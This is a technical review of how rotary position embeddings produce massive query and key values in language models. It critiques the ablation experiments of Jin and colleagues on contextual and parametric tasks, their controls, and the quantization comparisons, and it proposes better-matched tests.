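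These vectors also satisfy Jonasson's bounds. The angle from the ordinary query to the ordinary key is 4.06 radians, which is above the bound of 3.98 for this pair over 8,192 tokens. The start token also keeps its advantage under rotation. Its product rises from 24.9 to about 34 at a distance of 3,600 tokens and is still about 20 at the end of the context.

Other measurements suggest that this arrangement is common. Chen and colleagues found that, across all layers, two dimensions supplied about 75% of the positive part of the score between ordinary queries and sink keys. In about 80% of cases the two formed an exact rotary pair, typically around pair 55 of 64. Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, looked at whole queries and keys in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and OLMo 7B. The queries and keys formed two separate tight clusters, and the average dot product between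 them was negative. RoPE made this average more negative as the text grew longer, and it rose again only after the text exceeded the training length, just as an offset feature falls first and recovers late.

Wertheimer and colleagues describe the sink slightly differently from Jonasson. In their account, the sink's key is so short that its product with any query is close to zero, and zero is enough to beat a negative average. Chen and colleagues found clearly positive alignment, with a cosine of about 0.5 between ordinary queries and the sink key, compared with about −0.2 between ordinary queries and ordinary keys. On their measurements, the sink wins mainly because queries point towards its key, and the low scores of ordinary keys widen the gap. (The sink's unusual key comes from a massive activation in the hidden state.)

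### How well the bounds identify large pairs

Jonasson tested the bounds on every head of Phi-1, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. An outlier here is a pair whose mean key is longer than a fixed length of 6, 9 or 12, whereas a massive value is defined by a relative threshold. The table lists the share of outliers that are slow enough to be offset features, and the share that also exceed the bound on the angle. The last column uses an angle bound that is 0.1 radians lower.

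| Model | Mean key longer than | Outliers | Slow enough | Also above the angle bound | Bound lowered by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 6 | 634 | 97% | 88% | 94% |
| Phi-1 | 9 | 252 | 99% | 94% | 98% |
| Phi-1 | 12 | 46 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6 | 1,242 | 95% | 72% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 9 | 730 | 100% | 79% | 94% |
| Llama 2 7B | 12 | 180 | 100% | 79% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 | 640 | 92% | 66% | 84% |
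| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 9 | 464 | 100% | 68% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 12 | 352 | 100% | 74% | 97% |

Outliers meet both bounds much more often than expected by chance. At least 92% of them are in the roughly 30% of pairs in these models that are slow enough. They exceed the angle bound in 66% to 100% of cases, compared with about a third for random angles. Many of the remaining outliers miss the bound only narrowly. If pair 12 were 0.1 radians short, it would rise above its starting value only in the last 200 of Phi-1's 2,048 tokens.

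The 640 outliers Jonasson counts in DeepSeek are only 40 different keys, because all 16 query heads in a layer share one rotary key and Jonasson counts each key 16 times. The bounds for this model also depend on which context length is used. Jonasson lists 163,840 tokens, but at that length none of the pairs would rotate slowly enough at the standard speeds. The reported numbers match a context of 4,096 tokens, or equivalently 163,840 tokens with the slow pairs slowed 40-fold.

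The table reports recall, the share of outliers that the bounds capture, but not the share of slow pairs that are outliers. The counts allow an estimate of the second share. In Phi-1, about 16% of the slow pairs have mean keys longer than 6, compared with 0.2% of the faster pairs. In Llama 2 7B, the figures are about 6% and 0.1%. Slow rotation is therefore nearly a requirement for a large pair in these models, but most slow pairs are not large.

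The evidence is also correlational. Jonasson reports that the large pairs cluster around the bound on the angle, and a different purpose would put them in the same place. Suppose that training simply makes ordinary keys score as low as possible on average, so that the sink stands out. The average of cos(φ − θp) over all distances from 0 to P is

cos(φ − θP/2) · sin(θP/2) / (θP/2)

For any pair that turns by less than 2π, this average is lowest when φ = π + θP/2, which is Jonasson's bound. At a total turn of 2π, the average is zero whatever the angle, so such a pair cannot keep the attention scores of ordinary keys low. Both bounds therefore fit a pair that serves the sink at least as well as one that suppresses distant tokens.

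### Fast and medium pairs select a distance

Heads in Phi-1 that attend to the preceding token appear to use the fastest pair, pair 0, as such heads do in Gemma 7B. Pair 0 turns by 1 radian per token. In the heads where it is largest, the angle φ is also about 1 radian, so the cosine peaks at a distance of one token.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, studied heads like this in Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. If a head always attends to the token a fixed distance back, its attention weights form a diagonal line, or slash, when plotted. The study counted a head as slash-dominant if the token at a fixed distance received at least 10% of the head's attention on average, over 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens. All three models had such heads for distances below five tokens. On prompts of random tokens, most of these heads still gave the token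 at that distance more than half as much attention as before, so the pattern depends little on what the text means.

In these heads, the queries, the keys, or both are nearly the same for every token. Cheng and colleagues trace this similarity in the first layer to large constant bias terms in Qwen2.5, and to a direction that all token embeddings share in the other two models. Because content varies so little, rotation produces most of the differences between scores.

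To find out which rotation speeds matter, Cheng and colleagues divided the pairs into fast, medium and slow groups of about 21 each, then recalculated the attention with six pairs from one group left unrotated. The slash weakened most when the unrotated pairs were fast, mildly when they were medium and least when they were slow. The slow group's result is partly a consequence of its speed, because even its fastest pair in Llama 3 turns by only about one radian over 6,000 tokens, so stopping it changes little. The test shows that slow rotation contributes little to choosing a nearby token. It doesn't show what would happen if the large slow values were removed, because it left the sizes of all queries and keys unchanged.

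### Position or meaning

Jin and colleagues instead argue that slow pairs contain little information about position, and that the massive values there encode "rich semantic content rather than positional information". Their evidence is that overwriting the values harms contextual tasks much more than parametric ones. But this supports the semantic reading only if overwriting them would have had a different effect had their role been positional.

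Several other papers favour a positional role. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) argues that massive values are positional information stored in the query and key matrices. According to the paper, when a particular distance between tokens becomes useful for prediction early in training, the frequencies that track it receive most of the learning signal and their weights grow. *AdaRoPE* (2026) reports that slow pairs can play a positional role in an artificial task. As the window of relevant tokens grew from 1 to 32, 128 and 512, the largest contributions to the score shifted from fast pairs to slower ones. This result does not establish that the very slow bands in large models play the same role.

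The two readings are also closer than their names suggest. Barbero and colleagues call the slow pair in Gemma's apostrophe head a semantic channel, but the vectors they print distinguish only the start token from all others, which is little information about a token's identity. Separating three possible roles is more useful, because overwriting the values would have a different effect under each.

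- **Matching content.** If the values encode what a query is looking for and what a key offers, heads should lose the ability to find relevant tokens. The damage should appear at any distance, and protecting the sink tokens should not prevent it.
- **Suppressing distant tokens.** If the values keep distant tokens out, the damage should grow with the length of the prompt and nearly vanish in short ones.
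- **Supporting the sink.** If the values mainly direct spare attention to a sink, overwriting them should spread that attention over ordinary tokens, in short prompts as well as long ones. Leaving the sink tokens' keys intact should prevent much of the damage.

The last two roles could also produce a gap between contextual and parametric tasks simply because their prompts differ in length, not because they draw on different kinds of knowledge. A true-or-false question about a city is only a few tokens long, so it has no distant tokens to let in and few ordinary tokens to absorb the attention that the sink loses. A film review or a passkey prompt has many more of both.

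The shortest passkey test that Jin and colleagues use can separate the second role, distance suppression, from the other two. Its prompts have at most 128 tokens, and over that distance the dominant pair in Llama 3 8B, around number 43, turns by only 0.02 radians. The pair's contribution is therefore practically the same at every distance, and softmax cancels it. If overwriting the massive values ruins performance even on this test, losing distance suppression in that pair cannot be the reason.

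## Replacing the largest query and key values: the experiment of Jin and colleagues

In the main experiment of Jin and colleagues, overwriting the massive values cut Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the shortest passkey test from 100% to 9%. Accuracy fell to 9% in Qwen2.5-7B and 2% in Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3-8B, this result rules out the loss of distance suppression in the dominant pair as the cause, but the massive values could still be matching content or supporting the attention sink. The comparison with tasks that test stored facts is harder to interpret, because the two groups of tasks differ in much besides where the answer comes from.

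### Which entries change, and when

In the prefill phase, a language model processes the whole prompt and stores the key and value vectors of every token. In the decode phase, it writes the answer one token at a time, and each new token attends to the stored keys. Jin and colleagues overwrote entries in both queries and keys, but only during prefill. They argue that disrupting both phases would damage the model's basic ability to produce language. If performance drops when only prefill is disrupted, they reason, the cause must be how the model processes the prompt.

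That argument is only partly right. If the model stores the overwritten keys, they affect every token of the answer. The answer's tokens have intact queries and keys, so a long answer depends on a mixture of overwritten and intact keys, which did not occur in training. A one-word answer mostly avoids this mixture because the model produces its first word at the end of prefill.

The three models are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them further to follow requests. The standard replacement value is the mean of all query entries across tokens, heads and dimensions. Jin and colleagues also tried zero and the minimum, and for Gemma the maximum.

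It is less clear which entries they replaced. They define massive dimensions by their norm and write that they replaced values at the massive indices, but their equation replaces only the most positive entry in each head at each token. For example, if a dimension is massive by its norm and holds 12, −16 and 0 at three tokens, the equation replaces the 12 but leaves the −16, and at the second token it replaces an ordinary positive entry in another dimension instead.

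If both dimensions of a rotary pair change sign in every query and key, the attention scores stay the same. Training therefore doesn't favor large positive entries over large negative ones, and a rule that selects only positive entries would miss the large negative ones. The text and the equation describe different interventions, and only the released code can show which one produced the results.

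But even the narrower rule, which replaces one entry per vector, can disable a large pair. In the apostrophe head of Gemma 7B that Barbero and colleagues analysed, ordinary queries are close to (−4.1, 11.3) in the slow pair and ordinary keys to (11.2, −3.5). Suppose that 11.3 and 11.2 are the largest entries in their vectors and that the mean is about zero. Replacing them with the mean leaves (−4.1, 0) and (0, −3.5), and the dot product changes from −85.5 to 0. The start token's key in this pair is (−2.5, 1.3). If its largest entry lies in another dimension, its product with the changed query is about 10.3. The start token's advantage in the score then falls from 6.9 to 0.64, and its weight drops from about 1,000 times an ordinary token's to about twice, which nearly removes the sink.

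### Results in the three models

The table gives accuracy in percent before and after Jin and colleagues replaced the massive values with the mean. For the passkey tests, the numbers in brackets are the maximum prompt length and the length of the code.

| Task | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.9 → 4.0 | 81.3 → 15.1 | 86.6 → 16.1 |
| AQUA | 53.5 → 9.7 | 63.8 → 16.5 | 56.7 → 19.7 |
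| Passkey (128, 6) | 100 → 9 | 100 → 2 | 100 → 9 |
| Passkey (256, 12) | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 1 |
| Passkey (1,024, 48) | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| IMDB | 95.4 → 11.0 | 94.7 → 1.8 | 96.8 → 6.5 |
| Cities | 99.4 → 88.2 | 99.7 → 76.4 | 97.7 → 81.5 |
| Sports | 95.0 → 74.5 | 91.0 → 73.5 | 95.0 → 74.0 |
| Art | 93.5 → 64.0 | 84.0 → 68.0 | 96.0 → 69.5 |
| Technology | 92.5 → 74.9 | 81.0 → 72.0 | 90.0 → 71.0 |
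| Celebrity | 95.0 → 73.0 | 92.5 → 82.0 | 93.5 → 71.0 |

Scores on the six contextual tasks collapsed in all three models, while scores on the five parametric tasks fell by between 9 and 30 points. As a control, Jin and colleagues overwrote the smallest entries instead. No score changed by more than 2.7 points, and the largest change was a gain.

Cities has 1,496 statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." For the other four parametric tasks, a language model wrote the questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked them, and human reviewers then checked them again. The reviewers rejected 8% to 11% of the questions, and the final sets have 200 each. With 200 questions, a score near 75% has a margin of error of about six points. Some questions are also debatable. For example, the expected answer to whether ASCII "is limited to 256 characters" is "No", although ASCII has only 128.

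The results hardly depend on the replacement value. Llama-3-8B scored 4.0% on GSM8K with the mean, 1.6% with zero and 2.7% with the minimum. Gemma-2-9B scored between 14.3% and 15.2% across the four values. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that the finding is robust.

The agreement among the four versions is weaker support than it seems, because softmax would produce much of it anyway. Softmax cancels the contribution of any dimension that holds the same constant in every key, whether that constant is zero or very large, so the four versions are nearly the same test. They do rule out the possibility that an unlucky choice of replacement value caused the damage.

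The agreement is more informative about long answers. Once the model starts generating its answer, the new keys are intact, so a constant in the prompt's keys no longer cancels between prompt and answer. The replacement value should then shift attention towards one or the other. GSM8K answers are long, yet the scores barely changed with the replacement value. This suggests that mixing overwritten and intact keys is not the main cause of the collapse, although scores this close to zero leave little room for differences.

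### How much recall the models lose

Jin and colleagues describe the disrupted parametric scores as comparable to the original ones. But guessing should score about 50% on these questions if each set has as many true cases as false ones. Jin and colleagues do not give the proportions, but of the twelve example questions they print, six are true and six are false.

The share of above-chance accuracy that a model loses is

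(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 50)

For Llama-3-8B, the ratio is 11.2/49.4, or 23%, on Cities and 29.5/43.5, or 68%, on Art. The table gives the result for every model and task.

| Task | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 23% | 47% | 34% |
| Sports | 46% | 43% | 47% |
| Art | 68% | 47% | 58% |
| Technology | 41% | 29% | 48% |
| Celebrity | 49% | 25% | 52% |

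After correcting for guessing, the average loss on the knowledge tests is 44%, more than twice the 20% calculated from the raw scores. Llama-3-8B, for example, lost about two thirds of its demonstrated knowledge of art. On GSM8K, where guessing earns almost nothing, the loss is 95% in Llama-3-8B and 81% in the other two models. On the passkey tests it is between 91% and 100%. The losses on GSM8K and the passkey tests are therefore still larger than those on the knowledge tests, but the knowledge losses are no longer small.

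The correction assumes that a disrupted model guesses when it no longer knows the answer. If the model gives an unusable reply instead, the floor is 0% and the correction exaggerates the loss. Gemma could have scored 76.4% on Cities by answering every question and guessing on about 47% of them, or by giving unusable replies to 23.6% of the questions and answering the rest correctly, in which case it need not have forgotten anything. Jin and colleagues do not report how many replies were unusable, so the figures in the table are best read as upper estimates of lost knowledge.

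The Cities scores are also evidence that the models can still use their prompts at least partly. Judging whether Lodz is in the Dominican Republic requires processing both names and comparing the claim with stored information. Llama-3-8B still judged 88% of the statements correctly, so the disruption leaves much of its ability to process a short prompt intact.

### Models that no longer answer the question

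IMDB is also a choice between two answers, "Negative" and "Positive", but the disrupted models scored only 11.0%, 1.8% and 6.5%. Failing to understand the reviews would not produce such low scores, because a model that still answered with one of the two words would be right about half the time on a balanced sample. To score 1.8%, it would have to either get nearly every review wrong, which takes understanding, or stop giving either answer.

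An unbalanced sample could also contribute. Jin and colleagues used 1,000 reviews but do not report how many were positive, and both reviews they print are negative. If most of the sample were negative, a model that always answered "Positive" would score close to zero. However, the AQUA results suggest missing answers. AQUA offers five options, so guessing would score about 20%, and all three disrupted models scored below that.

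The sample outputs for IMDB show that, for at least some of the reviews, the models gave no classification at all. Gemma-2-9B congratulated the user on planning to make a film. Qwen2.5-7B offered to continue a story in which a character named Lena attends a film festival, perhaps in Stockholm, and discusses Ingmar Bergman. Llama-3-8B wrote "I am a helpful movie critic who can help me", then repeated its instructions in the first person.

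The outputs do contain a lot of material from the prompt, though. Jin and colleagues print a review of a film about a Swedish drama student named Lena, which mentions Stockholm, Bergman and politics. The Qwen reply repeats all of these, so it very probably responds to that review. Llama's sentence is the system instruction with "You are" changed to "I am". Another Llama output reads like a full review followed by the task instruction, apparently copied from the prompt. The models kept names, topics and whole phrases but didn't do what the user had asked, so "contextual understanding" is too broad a name for what they lost. The examples were selected, so they don't show how common this failure was.

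Jin and colleagues also measured perplexity. For Llama-3-8B, it rose from 8.4 to 112.6 on IMDB, from 3.2 to 10.3 on AQUA and from 4.2 to 8.4 on GSM8K. Perplexity also rose for the other two models, but much less on IMDB, from 14.4 to 48.1 for Gemma-2-9B and from 8.5 to 14.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. Overwriting the smallest entries changed perplexity very little.

A second measure, 2-gram diversity, is the number of distinct two-word sequences in the output divided by the total number. A low value indicates repetition. Diversity fell in most cases but not all. Gemma's fell from 0.81 to 0.09 on IMDB but rose from 0.65 to 0.72 on GSM8K. The published numbers are not fully consistent. For Llama-3-8B on IMDB, the main text reports a perplexity of about 80 and a diversity of about 0.1, but the appendix reports 112.6 and 0.67.

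Jin and colleagues note that perplexity can mislead, because a model that repeated one phrase endlessly scored an excellent 2.99. They therefore added a readability rate, which combines human judgement with GPT-4's. But their example of an unreadable output is fluent English, in which the model ignores its task, rejects the premise of a story as disturbing and suggests a more constructive topic.

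All of these measurements come from the contextual tasks. Without perplexity on the parametric questions, or on ordinary text without a task, it is unclear whether the disruption damages the use of context specifically or language processing in general.

### Long answers multiply small errors

A yes/no question needs one correct word. A passkey answer contains 6, 12 or 48 digits, and presumably all of them have to be right. Suppose that a disrupted model copies each digit correctly with probability p, independently of the others. A score of 9% on six-digit codes then requires

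p = 0.09^(1/6) ≈ 0.67

With the same p, the model would get 0.67¹² ≈ 0.8% of the twelve-digit codes right and practically none of the 48-digit codes. The reported scores are 0% to 1% for the twelve-digit codes and 0% for the 48-digit codes. So a model that still copied two out of three digits correctly would get almost exactly the same passkey results as Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The same arithmetic applies to word problems. GSM8K problems typically take two to eight steps. Gemma-2-9B kept 19% of its original score, which is about what would happen if a problem took five steps, all of which had to succeed, and each survived with a probability of 0.71. That 29% loss per step is smaller than the average loss above chance on the parametric tasks. In principle, equal damage to each step could therefore produce a wide gap between the final scores.

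The wrong answers favour Jin and colleagues' interpretation. They write that after the disruption a model may give no response at all in the 128-token passkey test, which a series of small copying errors would not explain. Accuracy on IMDB also collapsed, even though each answer is a single word and so errors cannot multiply across it. Multiplied errors probably explain part of the difference between short and long codes, but not the whole pattern. Reporting the share of correct digits would show how large that part is.

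Another problem with GSM8K is that it mixes reading with reasoning. In one of its problems, Tim has 30 fewer apples than Martha, Harry has half as many as Tim, and Martha has 68. The model must find the two numbers, attach them to the right people, calculate 68 − 30 = 38, remember the 38 and halve it. A disruption could break any of these steps. The passkey test partly addresses this problem, because it involves no calculation and the disrupted models still fail it. A failure of retrieval would therefore be enough to ruin performance on GSM8K, but the passkey test doesn't show how much of the GSM8K loss comes from retrieval. Giving the models the bare expression (68 − 30)/2 would show how much of the loss remains when there is hardly anything to read.

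### Short prompts also fail

Most of the contextual prompts are also much longer than the parametric ones, so length alone could account for some of the gap.

The 128-token passkey test is one answer to this. An intact model always passes it, and in the example Jin and colleagues print, the code appears twice near the end, so the model has to look back only a short way. But the prompt is still several times longer than a yes/no question.

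A test in their appendix addresses the objection better. Each problem gives two inequalities and asks the model to choose a conclusion from three numbered options, for example "A > B, B > C, what is the relation between A and C?" The whole prompt is a few dozen tokens long. Replacing the largest values cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 77% to 3% and Mistral-7B's from 59% to 12%. So accuracy on a contextual task can fall sharply even when the prompt is nearly as short as a parametric question.

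Guessing among three options would score about 33%, so these models too must often have failed to give a valid choice. Yet after the same disruption, Qwen2.5-7B could still answer between 69.5% and 81.5% of the short true-or-false questions in the parametric tasks. Something about the inequality problems, other than length, made them much more vulnerable to the disruption. It could be the need to combine two statements from the prompt, as Jin and colleagues would expect. It could also be the answer format. To choose option 2, a model has to connect the number to the text beside it, whereas it can answer "yes" or "no" without looking anything up.

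### The smallest entries are a weak control

The control is meant to show that overwriting other entries would not have the same effect as overwriting massive values. Jin and colleagues replaced between 1 and 20 of the smallest entries in each vector, and accuracy stayed roughly level. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, remained between 75% and 85% on GSM8K and above 90% on IMDB.

If "smallest" means closest to zero, this result was almost certain in advance. Suppose a vector has one entry equal to 20 and 127 ordinary entries drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The 20 entries closest to zero hold about 0.05% of the vector's squared length, while the single large entry holds about 76%. Replacing those 20 entries with a mean near zero hardly changes any attention score. The control therefore shows that some entries do not matter, but it cannot show that the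 massive ones matter more than their share of the squared length would predict.

The descriptions of the control also differ. The published equation selects the minimum, which literally means the most negative entry. That entry is often far from zero and may well belong to a massive dimension. If so, the control would be a severe test, but its result would be baffling, since large negative entries should matter as much as large positive ones. In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, Jin and colleagues wrote "Smallest" in the equation and labelled the same condition "Destroy Except Massive Value" in a figure. That label would suit a third intervention, which destroys everything except the massive values.

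In a seemingly much stronger version of the control, Jin and colleagues also replaced the smallest entries in Gemma-2-9B with the maximum, and the model still scored 81.4% on GSM8K. Softmax may again explain the score, since it would cancel a large constant placed in the same dimension of every key. The result therefore may not show that a large change to a query or key is harmless in itself. Random values of the same size would make a fairer comparison, because they would not cancel in this way.

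Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, later studied a related question with better controls. Bayram zeroed slow dimensions in retrieval heads and compared the result with zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen dimensions. Bayram also zeroed the same slow dimensions in other heads of the same layers, varied the number of dimensions zeroed, and measured perplexity on plain text. These controls rule out the possibility that removing any set of dimensions, in any head, would have the same effect. They do not equalise the size of the change, because random dimensions still have smaller values on average than massive ones.

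### Models without RoPE

Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment on two models without RoPE. OPT-2.7B fell from 5.0% to 2.0% on GSM8K and from 76.0% to 60.1% on Cities. Jamba-1.5-mini fell from 72.8% to 50.2% on GSM8K and from 96.5% to 75.2% on Cities. Because performance fell on both kinds of task, they suggest that massive values in such models mix positional and semantic information, whereas RoPE lets the two separate.

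Scores on Cities dropped by 16 points in OPT and 21 in Jamba, which don't use RoPE, and by 11, 16 and 23 points in the three models that do. Jin and colleagues call this effect subtle in the models with RoPE and substantial in those without it, but the damage to parametric knowledge is similar in both groups. The groups differ mainly on GSM8K, where Jamba lost only 31% of its score and the models with RoPE lost 81% or more.

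Neither Jamba nor OPT isolates the effect of RoPE. Jamba's architecture is a simpler explanation for its resilience. For every attention layer, it has seven Mamba layers, which pass information along the text without attention. Overwriting queries and keys therefore leaves most of its layers untouched, and these can still carry information from the prompt. OPT has attention in every layer, but it solved only 5% of the problems even before the overwriting, so its GSM8K result is weak evidence.

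### What a matched test would need

Jin and colleagues' strongest evidence is that the same ordering appears in three models from different developers, and in tasks as different as copying a number and judging a film. No single objection applies to all of these results. Multiplied errors do not apply to IMDB, prompt length does not apply to the inequality problems, and arithmetic does not apply to the passkeys. A common cause is still possible, because all of these tasks require the model to follow an instruction about the form of the answer, and the samples show models failing to do this.

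A matched test would have two conditions that differ only in the source of the answer, and both could use the Cities statements. In the parametric condition, the model would judge a statement about a real city. In the contextual condition, the prompt would first give the country of an invented city, and the model would then judge a statement about that city, worded as in the parametric condition. Each condition would have a short version and a version with several hundred tokens of filler.

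The four results would help distinguish between the explanations. If massive values specifically serve the use of context, the models should fail on the invented cities in both versions and on the real cities in neither. If length causes the failures, the models should succeed on both kinds of city in the short version and fail on both in the long one. If the models stop answering, unusable replies should increase in all four cases. The test should therefore also compare the probabilities that the models give to "true" and "false", which yields a result even when a model would have written something else.

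Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, came close to such a design, but they intervened on the hidden state rather than on queries and keys. In four neighbouring layers, they shuffled the "dark space" between tokens. This is a part of the hidden state that has almost no direct effect on which word the model predicts next. They left the first token unchanged, so damage to its role as a sink cannot explain their results.

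Kuleshova and colleagues used the Cities, Sports and Celebrity questions of Jin and colleagues as their parametric tasks. In their contextual tasks, a passage contained a false statement, and the right answer was the one the passage gave. They scored both groups by counting how often the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the alternative. The model did not have to write anything, which avoids the problems of unusable replies and long answers.

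Their control was also better matched, because they shuffled a different part of the hidden state and chose the size of that part so that shuffling it worsened the prediction of ordinary Wikipedia text by the same amount. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model preferred the right answer. NQ-Swap and ConflictQA are the contextual tasks.

| Model and task | Intact | Dark space shuffled | Control part shuffled |
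|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, NQ-Swap | 88 | 22 | 81 |
| Qwen3-8B, ConflictQA | 98 | 54 | 99 |
| Qwen3-8B, Cities | 100 | 99 | 83 |
| Qwen3-8B, Sports | 95 | 93 | 81 |
| Qwen3-8B, Celebrity | 96 | 95 | 80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NQ-Swap | 83 | 65 | 87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ConflictQA | 96 | 92 | 96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Cities | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In Qwen3-8B, each intervention mainly harms the tasks that the other spares. This is much better evidence for a split than a control that harms nothing, because it shows that the parametric questions are not too easy to fail. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect is weaker and the control does no harm, so the evidence for a split is weaker.

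Kuleshova and colleagues also tracked a third answer on NQ-Swap, a plausible name that is neither in the passage nor in the model's stored knowledge. After the shuffling, the stored answer and this distractor became more likely by almost the same amount. The models could no longer use the passage, but the change did not specifically favor their stored knowledge. A test of massive values needs the same check before anyone can conclude that a disrupted model falls back on its stored knowledge. Even here, a difference in length remains, because the parametric questions came without a passage and so had much shorter prompts.

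No published study appears to have added random noise to massive query and key dimensions, which would usefully complement replacing them with a constant. A constant removes everything a dimension contributes to the differences between tokens, whereas researchers could increase noise gradually and see which tasks fail first. If yes/no questions about invented cities failed at a much lower noise level than questions about real ones, the evidence for the split would not depend on comparing a film review with a one-line question. Adding noise to every key except the sink's would also show how much of the damage comes from losing the sink.

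## Two indirect tests: contradictory context and low-precision arithmetic

Jin and colleagues give two more pieces of evidence that massive values help a model use context. In one experiment, they put a false statement before a factual question. In another, they compared methods that compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely.

### A false statement before the question

Jin and colleagues took the questions from the Cities set. In one prompt, they tell the model that geographical knowledge has changed and that New York is now in the United Kingdom, then ask whether New York is still in the United States. They still count the original answer, "yes", as correct. The intact Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B scored about 50%, and both scored clearly higher after the researchers overwrote the massive values.

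This result is expected if the disruption impairs the use of context more than the recall of stored facts. An intact model has two conflicting sources, the prompt and its own weights. If the disruption cuts off the prompt, the model should return to the stored answer. In the main experiment every score fell, and unusable replies or accumulated errors could have contributed to that, but they cannot easily explain the rise in this one.

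But following the prompt is not clearly a mistake. The prompt states that the facts have changed, and "no" is a reasonable answer to the question that follows. Kuleshova and colleagues give credit for the prompt's answer, so the disruption made the models worse under their scoring. The answers moved from the prompt towards the weights under either scoring rule, as the split predicts, but whether this is an improvement depends on the rule.

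Jin and colleagues describe the intact models' 50% score as random guessing, which may also be wrong. They do not say how they altered questions whose true answer is "no", such as whether Lodz is in the Dominican Republic. The false statement could place Lodz in a third country or in the Dominican Republic. The table gives the expected scores if half the true answers are "yes" and the model knows every fact.

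| Behaviour | Statement names a third country | Statement names the country in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the statement | 50% | 0% |
| Answers from memory | 100% | 100% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% |

A model that answered according to every false statement could therefore score exactly 50% without guessing. It would get every "yes" question wrong and every "no" question right, whereas a guessing model would get half of each right. Separate scores for the two kinds of question would distinguish these cases.

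A bigger problem is that a model that uses its prompt poorly would also ignore the false statement. Answering from memory only requires connecting the names in the question with a stored fact, while answering from the prompt also requires finding an earlier sentence and letting it override that fact. Almost any serious damage to queries and keys could break this extra step first. A matched control like that of Kuleshova and colleagues would test this. If equal damage to other dimensions also made the model give the stored answer, massive values would have no special role in the effect.

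### How one large entry coarsens the grid

Quantization saves memory by storing numbers with fewer bits, typically 8, 4 or 2 instead of 16. A quantizer picks a step size for a group of numbers and rounds each number to the nearest multiple of the step. In the symmetric version that Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *SmoothQuant*, describe, the step is

largest magnitude in the group / (2^(b−1) − 1)

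where b is the number of bits. With 4 bits the divisor is 7, and the stored numbers run from −7 to 7 steps.

Suppose a key has the entries 0.35, −0.75 and 1.4. The step is 1.4/7 = 0.2, so the entries round to 0.4, −0.8 and 1.4, which is fairly accurate. If the group also has a fourth entry of 21, the step grows to 3, and the four entries round to 0, 0, 0 and 21.

In quantization research, a channel is a single dimension across all tokens. Xiao and colleagues estimate the number of levels available to a channel at b bits as 2^b times the channel's largest magnitude, divided by the largest magnitude in the group. In the example, this is 16 × 1.4/21, or about one level. Even with 8 bits, a channel whose largest magnitude is 1/100 of the group's has only two or three levels.

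Rounding on a shared grid preserves the large entry but erases the ordinary entries around it, which is nearly the opposite of overwriting the massive values. If accuracy drops, the most direct conclusion is that the ordinary entries matter.

### AWQ, SmoothQuant and GPTQ

Jin and colleagues compared three compression methods on Llama-3-8B. SmoothQuant stores both the weights and the activations, the intermediate values the model computes, in 8 bits. It divides each channel of a layer's input by a factor and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor. This keeps the layer's output the same but shrinks the large inputs, making them easier to round.

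*AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that compresses only the weights. The method finds the weights that receive the largest inputs, enlarges them before rounding and shrinks their inputs to match, which makes the rounding error smaller relative to the weights. In OPT-6.7B with 3-bit weights, doubling 1% of the weight channels in this way cut perplexity from 23.5 to 11.9, close to the uncompressed model's 10.9.

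GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) also compresses only the weights. It rounds a weight matrix column by column. After each column, it adjusts the unrounded weights so that the layer's output on a small sample of text, the calibration set, changes as little as possible.

With AWQ and SmoothQuant, Llama-3-8B stayed close to its original accuracy on all tasks. With GPTQ, it fell to about 75% of its original score on GSM8K and AQUA but largely kept its accuracy on Cities, Sports and Celebrity. Jin and colleagues conclude that AWQ and SmoothQuant preserve the model's use of context because they protect massive values, and that GPTQ harms it by leaving those values unprotected.

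The methods do not support this explanation well. AWQ and GPTQ leave the queries and keys at full precision, so a large query or key entry cannot make the rounding of its neighbours coarser, as it does in the example. Rounded weights only add small errors to the queries and keys they produce. SmoothQuant does round queries and keys, but by default it smooths only the inputs to the attention and feed-forward blocks. The large values that AWQ and SmoothQuant handle specially are in those inputs, not in the queries and keys.

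GPTQ also depends more on the calibration text than AWQ does. Lin and colleagues compressed OPT-6.7B to 3 bits and tested it on emails. Calibrating on biomedical abstracts instead of emails raised perplexity by 4.9 with GPTQ and by 0.5 with AWQ. Jin and colleagues do not name their calibration text, and a poor match between that text and mathematics could account for some of GPTQ's losses.

Plain rounding to the nearest step is a useful comparison because it protects nothing. On a set of Python problems, a 7B version of CodeLlama solved 38.5% uncompressed, 37.5% after plain 4-bit rounding and 32.0% after GPTQ. Missing protection cannot explain why GPTQ did worse than plain rounding, which has none. On GSM8K, GPTQ did better than plain rounding. Llama 2 13B scored 26.2% uncompressed, 21.2% with plain rounding, 24.3% with GPTQ and 25.3% with AWQ. GPTQ kept 93% of the original score, so a fall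 to 75% of the original score is not typical of the method. Jin and colleagues do not give the number of bits they used, which could make a large difference.

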